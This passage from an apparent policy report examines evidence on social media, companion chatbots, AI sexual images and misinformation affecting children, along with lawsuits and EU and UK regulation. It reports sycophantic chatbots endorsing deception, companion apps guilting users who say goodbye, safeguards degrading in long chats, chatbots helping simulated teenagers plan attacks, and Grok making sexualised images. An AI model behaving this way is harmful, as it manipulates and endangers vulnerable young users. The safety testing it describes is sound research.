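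Studies that follow children over several years cover the right ages, but they also disagree. Nagata and colleagues (2025), in *JAMA Network Open*, followed 11,876 American children for three years from the age of nine or ten. When children used social media more than they usually did, their depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, with coefficients of 0.07 and 0.09 in the two later intervals. Higher symptoms did not predict more use, which counts against the idea that unhappy children just go online more. But Cheng and colleagues at the University of Manchester (2025) followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found no evidence that heavier social media use or more gaming led to later symptoms of anxiety or depression in girls or boys. The studies differ in country, age range and questionnaires, any of which might explain the conflict.

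Screen time may be the wrong thing to measure. Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *JAMA*, followed 4,285 American children for four years and asked about compulsive use, such as struggling to stop or feeling distressed without the app. Nearly a third reported increasingly compulsive use of social media, and their risk of suicidal behaviour was about twice that of children whose compulsive use stayed low. Total screen time at the start of the study did not predict a higher risk. These findings fit the department's emphasis on design better than studies of hours do. However, the researchers did not vary the design of any app, and compulsive use may be an early sign of distress.

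None of these follow-up studies can rule out that something else changed at the same time. A girl whose classmates begin to bully her in March may spend more time on her phone and become depressed by summer, even if the phone didn't contribute to her depression. Comparing her with her own past controls for fixed differences between families, but not for the bullying. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who considers the case against social media weak, argued in *Nature* in 2024 that blaming it may distract from the real causes of young people's distress.

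A small average effect could also reflect either a large effect on a few children or a trivial effect on every child. If 2 per cent of children became worse by 1.5 standard deviations and nobody else changed, the average would move by only 0.03 standard deviations, but a regulator would have good reason to care. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to know who is affected and by what. The most useful experiment would switch off one feature at a time for a random group of teenagers. Platforms constantly run tests of this kind for commercial reasons, but outsiders rarely see the results.

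### Courts and regulators

A court can decide whether a company was careless, and whether that helped to injure a particular person, without settling how its product affects teenagers on average. In an American civil case, both claims only have to be more likely true than not.

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury reached the first American verdict on social media addiction. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., said she had become addicted as a child. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours and found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms. The vote on negligence was 10 to 2, according to the Daily Journal. The jurors also found that both companies had acted with malice, and assigned Meta 70 per cent of the $6 million in damages, half of which were punitive.

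Meta and Google both rejected the verdict. A Google spokesman said the case misunderstood YouTube, which he called a streaming platform, not a social media site (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and by July both companies had appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

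The woman's case was one of a few "bellwether" cases that judges picked to show how juries would react to similar claims. More than 3,000 such claims are pending in a joint California proceeding and over 3,000 more in a federal one. Most of the bellwether cases have settled without a verdict. Bansal (2026) reported in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* that Snap, the last defendant in a trial of two teenagers' claims, settled on 2 November. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, told her that the companies fear juries even though they have decent defences, because a plaintiff can hardly show that one specific feature caused her harm. Scientists have the same difficulty, and the settlements leave the question of causation unresolved.

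The largest settlement came on 26 August, days into a federal trial in Oakland. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and over $1 billion more to Texas, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The states had accused Meta of designing features that drive compulsive use and of misleading the public about the risks. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The judge quickly approved the main deal, as Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports.

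Meta's settlement limits teenagers to a combined two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook, with compulsory pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use and again at 60 and 90 minutes, according to the Illinois Attorney General. Meta must also block access from midnight to 6 a.m., hide "like" counts by default and let teenagers choose a chronological feed. But Bansal and Hendrix (2026) point out in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that the ranked feed remains the default and the settlement doesn't restrict infinite scroll. The payment is about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue. About $5 billion of it, along with tighter time limits, depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting equivalent obligations.

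A Harvard academic interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) noted that the deal requires Meta to look for secondary accounts, but expected determined teenagers to get around some of the limits. Even so, the limits will change several features for millions of minors at once, while rival apps may stay as they are, so researchers could learn a lot by comparing them. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the independent auditor's reports confidential.

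European regulators have come closer to challenging the ranking formula itself. In February 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that TikTok's infinite scroll and constant rewards could push users into "autopilot mode", in breach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. TikTok called this "categorically false", Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. The Commission issued provisional findings on the protection of minors in July and on "rabbit holes" on 6 November. A Commission official told journalists that the November case was "addressing a business model", Martin (2026) reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*. Officials believed it was the first enforcement action of its kind anywhere.

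Chan (2026) reported in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that the Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and to give more weight to what users say they want. The worked example shows why both changes are needed. If engineers dropped the chance of finishing from the formula and kept a comment at 5, the calm video would score 0.05 and the provocative one 0.40, a slightly wider gap than before. The calm video could move back up only if the formula also included a term for users' stated wishes.

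TikTok calls the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can respond before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of its annual revenue. The legal test differs from the scientific one. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the November case rests on duties to assess risks diligently and to take reasonable, effective steps against them. The Commission can win by showing that TikTok did too little about a foreseeable risk, without proving that the feed made any particular child ill.

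### What advertisers could change

Advertisers pay for most of these products, so they could in principle insist that they be designed differently. The department's April brief focuses on advertisers' leverage over AI companies, some of which are only now starting to sell advertising.

The department wants advertisers to prefer AI tools whose makers built in safeguards from the start, and to demand independent audits. It also wants AI companies to disclose whether payment influenced an answer, and to keep a snapshot of the AI-made content that appears beside each advertisement. Much of the argument appeals to advertisers' self-interest. Industry analysts flag 16 to 17 per cent of automated advertising transactions as fraudulent, and the brief cites a study in which traditional television gave the best returns while heavy spending on social media gave declining ones.

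Advertisers have made platforms change before, mainly when the demand was narrow. In February 2019 Disney, Nestlé and others suspended advertising on YouTube after a video showed predatory comments under clips of children. Within two weeks YouTube disabled comments on most videos featuring minors. In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies joined a broader boycott of Facebook over hate speech. Facebook agreed to an outside audit and created a senior civil rights post, but its revenue for that quarter rose by 22 per cent because millions of small businesses kept buying ads. Many large brands stopped advertising on Twitter, now X, after Elon Musk bought it in 2022. X sued a group of advertisers and their trade federation in 2024, and the federation closed its brand safety initiative within days.

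American regulators have since made joint pressure harder to apply. Three large agencies, Publicis, WPP and Dentsu, settled with the FTC in April 2026 over alleged "brand safety collusion". In effect, they can no longer give clients lists of outlets to avoid if those lists might look politically motivated, according to The Media Leader's *UN and CAN warn of AI-driven global information integrity crisis*. A list based on child safety should be easier to defend, but a cautious agency may decide against making one.

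The past campaigns were also about what appeared near the advertisements. They did not ask a platform to hold children's attention for less time, a change that would have left the advertisers with fewer views to buy.

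## Harms that AI adds: companion chatbots, sexual images and false content

The UN department's second premise is that AI adds to the harm young people already face online. AI might expose children to new harms, or make existing kinds of abuse or deception so easy that more people commit them. The evidence for each possibility differs considerably among companion chatbots, sexual images of children, and false content.

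### How many children use AI

UN officials often support the premise by saying that children are adopting AI "more than three times faster than adults", as UN News put it on 12 August. The wording comes from a UNICEF statement of 30 June, *Children are adopting AI technologies more than three times faster than adults* (2026), which draws on a survey described in UNICEF's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026). UNICEF and the polling company Ipsos interviewed about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17, and about 1,000 parents or caregivers, in each of ten countries, including Brazil, Mexico, Pakistan and Serbia. They asked whether each person had ever used AI, and gave products such as ChatGPT as examples. On average, 38 per cent of the children and 12 per cent of the parents had used it.

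Dividing 38 by 12 gives 3.2, so children were about three times as likely as their parents to have tried AI. This compares the two groups at one moment, but measuring speed takes at least two. UNICEF's wording is partly defensible because both groups started near zero when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so children's average pace between then and the survey must have been about three times their parents'. But the interviews ended in early 2025, so the survey can't show whether parents have been catching up since.

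The "1 in 10" children in the survey who asked AI about their worries were one in ten of those who had used AI, or roughly 4 per cent of all the children surveyed. In six of the ten countries, parents were more likely than children to have asked AI for advice.

The newest figures, from the United States, are much higher. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports a March survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a charity that also campaigns for online safety. Of those surveyed, 86 per cent had used some form of AI and 67 per cent had used a chatbot. The most common form, at 75 per cent, was the AI summary above search results, which a child may see without choosing to.

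Most popular chatbots have a minimum age of 13, but this achieves little. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), which reports a second survey by the same charity, found that 36 per cent of 9-year-olds and 55 per cent of 11-year-olds had used one. But only 11 per cent of the teenagers who used AI enjoyed it "a lot", and 4 per cent of young people named ChatGPT as the one platform they couldn't live without. Most children seem to treat chatbots as a tool, and the worry about dependence applies to a minority.

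### Who uses chatbots for company

Estimates of the size of that minority range from 12 to 72 per cent, but the surveys differed in what they asked and whom they sampled. The Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) has the lowest figure, and Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) has the highest. A Gallup poll described in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) falls in between.

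| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew (McClain and colleagues) | US, 13–17 | Getting emotional support from a chatbot | 12% |
| Gallup (Gault) | 16 countries, 15–22 | Using AI as a companion | 33% |
| Common Sense Media, 2026 | US children who use AI, 9–17 | Discussing feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | US, 13–17 | Ever using a digital friend or character | 72% |

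Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reports that the definition behind the 72 per cent included general tools such as ChatGPT. Michael Robb, Common Sense Media's head of research, told Education Week (2025) that he wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with ordinary chatbots. The figure is therefore not a reliable measure of how many teenagers have an AI friend. In Pew's surveys, teenagers turn to chatbots for comfort less than adults under 30 do, one in five of whom say they get emotional support from them (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

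### How a chatbot can foster dependence

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so chatbots can learn to side with the user. Cheng and colleagues at Stanford reported in 2025 that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did, even when the user described deceiving someone. Adults in their experiments trusted the agreeable answers more and wanted to use the chatbot again, but became less willing to repair a quarrel. If a 14-year-old falls out with her best friend, a chatbot can therefore agree that the friend was cruel, when a person might have asked what the girl had said first.

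Memory strengthens the attachment. Many chatbots store facts from earlier conversations, so they can later ask how the chemistry test went. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Education Week (2025) that memory and personalisation create "false therapeutic relationships" in which teenagers feel understood. Some companion apps also pressure users who try to leave, which is manipulative design of the same sort as the late-night streak reminder. De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard found in 2025 that over a third of replies to a goodbye across six popular apps used guilt, fear of missing out or similar tactics.

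Long conversations weaken safeguards in another way. Before each reply, the model processes the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. After hours of despairing talk, most of that text expresses despair, and the next reply tends to match it. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges.

### Tests with simulated teenagers

In November 2025 Common Sense Media and a Stanford Medicine laboratory published a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI using teenagers' accounts. Common Sense Media credited the companies with improving suicide prevention but found failures across other conditions, including anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis. The chatbots did well on short, scripted messages with obvious warning signs, but in longer conversations "performance degraded dramatically", the testers wrote (quoted in Harrison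 Dupré, *Fundamentally Unsafe*).

In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN used accounts posing as 13-year-old boys to test whether chatbots would help plan violent attacks. Eight of the ten would, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Only Claude reliably discouraged the user.

A much larger test followed in November 2026. Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Teen*, ran 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbots. Clinicians wrote 106 situations, one language model played the teenager, and another marked the conversations against 22 safety criteria. At chosen points, the researchers copied a conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the simulated teenager, such as agreeing or refusing to tell a parent.

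The researchers ran the conversations with and without an instruction that gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put a teenager's safety first. The instruction cut the overall failure rate from 43.3 to 24.9 per cent. The failure rate for emotional dependence fell from 54 to 15 per cent, although many of the better replies only partly met the standard. The rate of failure to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52 per cent.

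When the teenager challenged a chatbot's refusal to diagnose a mental health condition, failures on that criterion rose by 11.8 percentage points without the instruction and by 9.9 with it. Some chatbots save the reasoning they generate before a reply. When this reasoning mentioned a risk but lacked a full plan for dealing with it, 58 per cent of the replies still failed, compared with 66 per cent when it did not mention the risk.

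The overall rates are worst-case figures, because the researchers counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario. Without the instruction, the failure rates were 19.9 per cent with teenagers who accepted outside help and 23.7 per cent with those who declined it, about half the overall rate. The researchers tested the models through developers' interfaces, without all the protections that companies build into their own apps. No real teenager took part, and no conversation ran beyond 20 exchanges, whereas dependence presumably takes weeks to develop.

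The gap between products is more informative than the average. Without the instruction, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed 14.0 per cent of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 62.4 per cent of the time. Companies whose products failed most often could evidently do much better with existing technology.

### Deaths, lawsuits and what they can establish

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on the companion app Character.AI. His mother sued, and Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

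In October 2026 the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced another suit against OpenAI, over the death of a 15-year-old. It is one of 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), though not all of them concern children. It is still unclear whether the law can hold a developer responsible, as KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes. Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the states' claims resemble those that Meta had just settled.

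A complaint gives one side's account, and a settlement does not establish that a chatbot caused a death. Two-thirds of American children have used a chatbot, so some of those who die by suicide will have used one even if it played no part in their deaths. No one can calculate a rate of harm from the lawsuits either, because they leave out families who never saw the messages and teenagers whom a chatbot persuaded to get help. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to compare the chat records of young people who came to harm with those of similar young people who did not, and the companies hold most of those records.

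Surveys cover many more children but, like the social media studies, leave cause and effect unclear. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 American students aged 9 to 17. Those who turned to AI when in distress reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). JED's Kayla Anderson said it was unclear whether AI was contributing or distressed students were more likely to use it. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist, told NPR that preliminary data from other researchers suggest both.

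In a 2025 study, researchers at MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT in different ways for four weeks. Participants who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but they had chosen how much to use it, so heavy use may not have been the cause.

People were already growing attached to computer programs in the 1960s, when users confided in ELIZA, which mostly turned their own sentences back into questions. Teenagers have also found bad advice on internet forums for decades. Companion chatbots are new in kind because they adapt to one child, remember what the child said last month and are available all night, with nobody else in the conversation to notice that something is wrong. No one has measured how this combination affects the number of children who come to serious harm.

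### What companies have changed

Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, as Robb noted in a presentation on AI companions. OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025 and announced wider protections on 18 August 2026 in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Users get the teen version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI said this version was meant to avoid romance, claim no feelings and avoid making teenagers emotionally reliant on it.

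The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, ran more than 4,000 prompts in all, using the same ones before and after the teen version of ChatGPT launched. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play but failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that testers thought necessary. On more than a dozen accounts newly linked to a parent's, testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating without triggering an alert to the parent. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when testers said they were 13.

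OpenAI disputes the method. It told Fried (2026), for *Not safe for kids*, that much of the alert testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take hours, and that estimating a user's age can take two weeks. The testers did receive alerts on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute infers that alerts depend on accumulated history. OpenAI's explanation fits the result equally well, because those accounts had presumably finished linking. Testing accounts that had been linked for a week but had no such history would distinguish the two explanations. OpenAI also said it was showing hotline details to under-18s more often, but that doesn't show how many cases it still misses.

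The institute accepts money from AI companies, including some whose products it tests, though it says it keeps full editorial independence. Outsiders who test without permission risk breaking a company's terms. OpenAI, for example, bars unsolicited safety testing in its terms, according to eWeek's *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*, which describes how Meta's contractors posed as minors to test its rivals' chatbots.

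### AI-generated sexual images of children

The evidence that AI has made an existing harm worse is much stronger for sexual images, but published figures are hard to compare because some count victims, some count images and some count reports. One child may appear in hundreds of images, an image may show no identifiable child, and a report may contain one picture or thousands.

In the largest estimate of victims, UNICEF suggests that AI was used to make sexual images or videos of at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries within a year. In some of those countries, that was one child in 25. Thorn, an American child protection charity, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 and reported in 2025 that about one teenager in 17 had been a victim. Surveys miss children who never learn that an image exists, and may include some who wrongly believe that AI made a picture.

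The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, counts images and videos that its analysts have examined themselves. It confirmed 13 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Its totals depend partly on where analysts look, but better searching is unlikely to explain an increase of that size.

Reports of suspected abuse material are the least reliable guide to how much of it AI produces. American technology companies must report such material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which received about 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had filed the vast majority of the 2025 reports after finding suspected abuse material in data it had collected to train AI. Amazon's reports concern training data rather than AI output, so the hundredfold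 rise in reports does not show a similar rise in AI-made images.

One company's product decisions can change the number of sexualised images AI produces within days. Around the new year of 2026, Grok, the chatbot built into X, produced sexualised pictures of real people at users' request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group's definition of sexualised pictures included people in underwear or swimwear, so not every picture was illegal. The episode still supports the department's emphasis on design, because a safeguard built into Grok would have stopped pictures that moderators could not have removed fast enough.

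Fake sexual pictures existed long before AI, but AI has removed most of the skill and time needed to make them, so an ordinary classmate can now do it. It has also put more people at risk. A girl who has never sent anyone an intimate picture can become a victim because her photograph is on the school website, and the usual advice about what not to share does little to protect her. Investigators now have to work out whether a picture shows a real child who needs rescuing.

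### False content and AI answers

AI makes convincing fakes easy to produce, and people are poor at spotting them. In 2024, Diel and colleagues pooled 56 studies of deepfake detection and found an average accuracy of about 55 per cent, not clearly better than guessing. Most such experiments test adults, so they don't show whether teenagers do better because they see more synthetic media or worse because they know less about the world.

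False content can also deceive teenagers without AI. Breakstone and colleagues at Stanford showed 3,446 American high school students a real video from Russia that someone had falsely labelled as evidence of voter fraud in the United States. Just over half the students thought it was strong evidence, and only three found the source. Even a perfect detector of AI-made video would not have flagged it, because the footage was real.

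In January 2024 a fake recording of a head teacher making racist remarks spread through Pikesville High School, near Baltimore. The school's athletic director had made it with AI, and he later received a four-month jail sentence. Howard, Neudert and colleagues pointed out in *Digital misinformation/disinformation and children* that false stories also reach children who never saw them online, through friends, parents and teachers. No one knows how often AI fakes mislead children. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute who tracked the British, French and European elections of 2024 found only 27 pieces of AI-made content that went viral, but such content is cheaper and better now.

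In the United States, 19 per cent of teenagers get news from chatbots, according to the Pew figures in Courthouse News, and many more see AI summaries when they search. Only 35 per cent of the children Common Sense Media surveyed knew that AI can't tell true statements from false ones. About half had heard from their school how to judge whether information from AI is accurate.

In the largest test of accuracy, 22 public broadcasters led by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in mid-2025. Journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of about 3,000 answers. Sourcing was faulty in 31 per cent, and 20 per cent had major inaccuracies, such as outdated or invented details. The companies have since replaced those models, so the results do not show today's error rate. The broadcasters also did not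 compare the answers with what teenagers would otherwise have read or watched.

A chatbot may give one pupil a false answer that nobody else ever sees, so fact-checkers can't find it and correct it. This is a new kind of problem, because when a newspaper prints an error, every reader sees the same one and somebody can ask for a correction.

Private conversations with chatbots can also correct false beliefs. Costello and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2024 that a short exchange with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory reduced adults' belief in it by about a fifth, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

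### What children gain, and what restriction would cost

The effects of AI tutoring depend on how the developer sets up the tool. Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students an ordinary chatbot, a tutoring chatbot that offered hints without giving away the answer, or no AI. Practice scores rose by 48 per cent with the ordinary chatbot and by 127 per cent with the tutoring chatbot. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17 per cent worse than those who had practised without AI. The tutoring chatbot's safeguards prevented this loss, but its users did only about as well as the students who had practised without AI.

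A World Bank trial in Nigeria was more encouraging. Students who attended six weeks of after-school sessions with a chatbot and a teacher scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. But the comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the teaching time.

Teenagers report both benefits and drawbacks from using AI. The survey in Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* covered nearly 2,850 people aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France. In all three countries, most said AI helped them understand material more deeply, but a substantial share, especially in the United States, felt less creative when using it (Digital Wellness Lab, *Recommendations for Industry*). A Mexican teenager quoted in Duncan and Vosloo's *Skills for an AI world* (2026) said that AI "makes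 my work much faster, but it does worsen my research skills".

AI can give disabled children help that is otherwise scarce. Voss and colleagues gave children with autism aged 6 to 12 glasses with software that recognised facial expressions and gave the children cues. In a trial with 71 children, published in 2019, those who used the glasses at home alongside their usual therapy improved more in social skills than those who had the therapy alone. There is also some evidence that AI can provide emotional support. In a 2025 trial, depression fell more among adults who used Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy, than among those on a waiting list. But because the trial involved adults and clinicians supervised it, it is weak evidence that a general-purpose chatbot would help a 13-year-old using it alone.

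Restricting children's use of AI would therefore take benefits away from them, especially from those whose families can't afford a tutor. An estimated 13 million children in UNICEF's ten countries had used AI for homework. UNICEF found that children whose parents restricted their online activities were less likely to have used AI, and warned that overrestriction may keep children from developing digital skills. The finding is nearly self-evident, but the loss is real. None of these benefits requires a chatbot to flirt with a child or discourage a goodbye, so banning those features would do children little harm, while banning all chatbots for minors would do far more.

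The judgement is hardest for a teenager who has nobody else. Suppose a 15-year-old has just moved to a new town and has told only a chatbot that he is gay. He fears his parents would throw him out if they knew. If the company closes his account, he loses the one place he speaks openly. Alerting his parents could put him in danger. If the chatbot becomes his only friend, he may stop looking for others.

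Some evidence favours letting a child keep a companion chatbot. In a 2024 study by Maples and colleagues of 1,006 adult students who used the companion app Replika, 30 said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. They were volunteers describing their own experience, and there was no comparison group, but a government can't assume that withdrawing such a product would do no harm. In ITU's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child*, UN bodies asked for built-in safeguards against unhealthy attachment and said that any limit on children's access to information must be necessary and proportionate.

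Mock and colleagues tested something close to this boy's situation. When a simulated teenager refused outside help, failures over emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points without the teen safety instruction, but by only 1.6 with it. So a chatbot can keep talking to him without presenting itself as a substitute for people. It may still give up too soon. When the saved reasoning showed a decision to skip a safety step, the reason was almost always that the teenager had already said no. A good youth worker would raise the subject again another day and suggest someone other than his parents, such as a school nurse or an anonymous helpline. A test of 20 exchanges is too short to measure the result that matters for him, which is whether he has confided in another person a few months later.

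## Whether laws on AI already protect children

According to CADE's summary, the brief's third premise is that existing safety measures are not keeping pace with AI. A law can fall behind in several ways. A missing rule, where no legislature has covered the harm, calls for a new law. A scope gap, where a rule exists but its definitions leave out the product or the child, usually calls for an amendment. An enforcement gap, where a rule plainly applies but nobody acts on it, calls for a regulator with enough staff and the will to use its powers. A law that has not yet come into force counts as a missing rule because it does not yet protect anyone.

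### The EU's AI Act

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It has been in force since 2 February 2025 and covers any company that offers AI in the EU, wherever it is based.

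The ban applies only if every element is present. For example, a companion app might plead with a lonely 13-year-old whenever he says goodnight, and keep him up until three most nights. The app would be exploiting a weakness that comes with his age and changing what he does. A regulator would not have to prove that the developer intended this, because the article covers a system's effect as well as its objective. The company's best defence would probably be that lost sleep is not "significant harm". A chatbot that only gives him bad advice about dieting is probably outside the ban, even if the harm is serious, because it doesn't exploit a weakness. No authority appears to have fined anyone under this article over a child's use of a chatbot.

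The Act also has duties for general-purpose models, the large systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Developers must document their models, and those with the most powerful ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding documents, testing models, restricting their sale and imposing fines. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that amendments passed in July expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission unit in charge. But the EU's voluntary code of practice, which most large developers have signed, lists four risks that signatories must always assess, none of them specific to children: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

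The July amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, delayed some protections and added others. The Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI that marks exams or decides school admissions, and their developers must consider whether a system is likely to harm under-18s. These duties were due to start in August 2026 but will now start on 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The delay affects pupils whose schools use such systems, but not users of companion chatbots, which are not on the high-risk list.

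Legislators also banned "nudifier" apps and AI systems for making child sexual abuse material. One of the European Parliament's negotiators called the nudifier ban "a key part of the Parliament's mandate" in a statement carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, eleven months after sexualised pictures made by Grok caused an outcry.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

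Article 28 of the Digital Services Act is a broader clause on minors. It requires online platforms that minors can use to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security, and forbids advertising based on profiling when the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. All but the smallest platforms have had these duties since February 2024. The Commission's findings against TikTok on the protection of minors are still provisional.

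Article 28 does not cover ChatGPT because the European Commission classified it as a search engine rather than a platform. *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT had become a "very large online search engine", while Reddit and the gaming service Roblox had become very large platforms. A platform stores its users' material and spreads it to the public, which a search engine does not do. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, points out that the designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information and not the part that talks. Calling ChatGPT a platform would have brought it under Article 28, but it would also have given OpenAI a "safe harbour", the rule that shields hosts from liability for what users post.

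OpenAI must still assess risks, take steps to reduce them, undergo independent audits, provide access to data and publish transparency reports, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). The risks include harm to minors and to mental wellbeing. OpenAI counts 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU and has until January 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The data access could help researchers study what ChatGPT shows teenagers, though presumably only when it searches.

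### Britain's three conditions

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 covers services according to how they work. *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), from Ofcom, which enforces the Act, says that a chatbot falls outside it if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. The Act therefore covers a chatbot that searches the web but can exclude a companion app that only talks, even though the companion app may well be riskier for a lonely child.

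The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) says that the Online Safety Act already covers most of the chatbots that children use most. Their providers must act on material such as instructions for eating disorders. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, replies that calling the gap in the Act a "loophole" risks understating it, because the Act's duties apply to search and user-to-user services, and a chatbot's core function is neither. Both can be right, because ChatGPT is covered on the basis that it searches, but a teenager can talk to it for hours without triggering a search.

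Because of this gap, Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok app in early 2026 in the same way that it investigated X over Grok's images. Parliament responded quickly. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) explains that the Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April, created offences of making or supplying AI tools for child abuse images or fake intimate images. The Act also gave ministers the power to extend the Online Safety Act to AI services.

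Ministers have not yet used that power. On 8 December the government opened a seven-week consultation on it (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026), and it plans to lay regulations in 2027. The proposals cover illegal content, such as encouragement of suicide. They would not address chatbots that make children dependent on them, because this usually breaks no criminal law. The government has separate plans for compulsory breaks for under-18s and a ban on sexual role-play, and has promised regulations by July 2027.

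The most detailed British advice on emotional dependence on AI is meant for schools. Under Department for Education standards, quoted in CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026), suppliers of classroom AI should ensure that their products do not imply that they have emotions, cultivate personal relationships with users, or use phrases such as "No one else will understand". The companion app on a pupil's phone may offer none of these protections, even if her school's AI maths tutor does.

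Where the Act does apply, it has achieved little so far. Ofcom fined the operator of one nudifier site £50,000 in November 2025 for having no age checks. In November 2026 the chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee told witnesses that Ofcom had found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties began (transcript of *The Online Safety Act*, 2026). Nine months is a short time, and Woodhouse (2026) expects full implementation only by mid-2027 (*The Online Safety Act*, House of Commons Library briefing).

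### State laws and Congress in the United States

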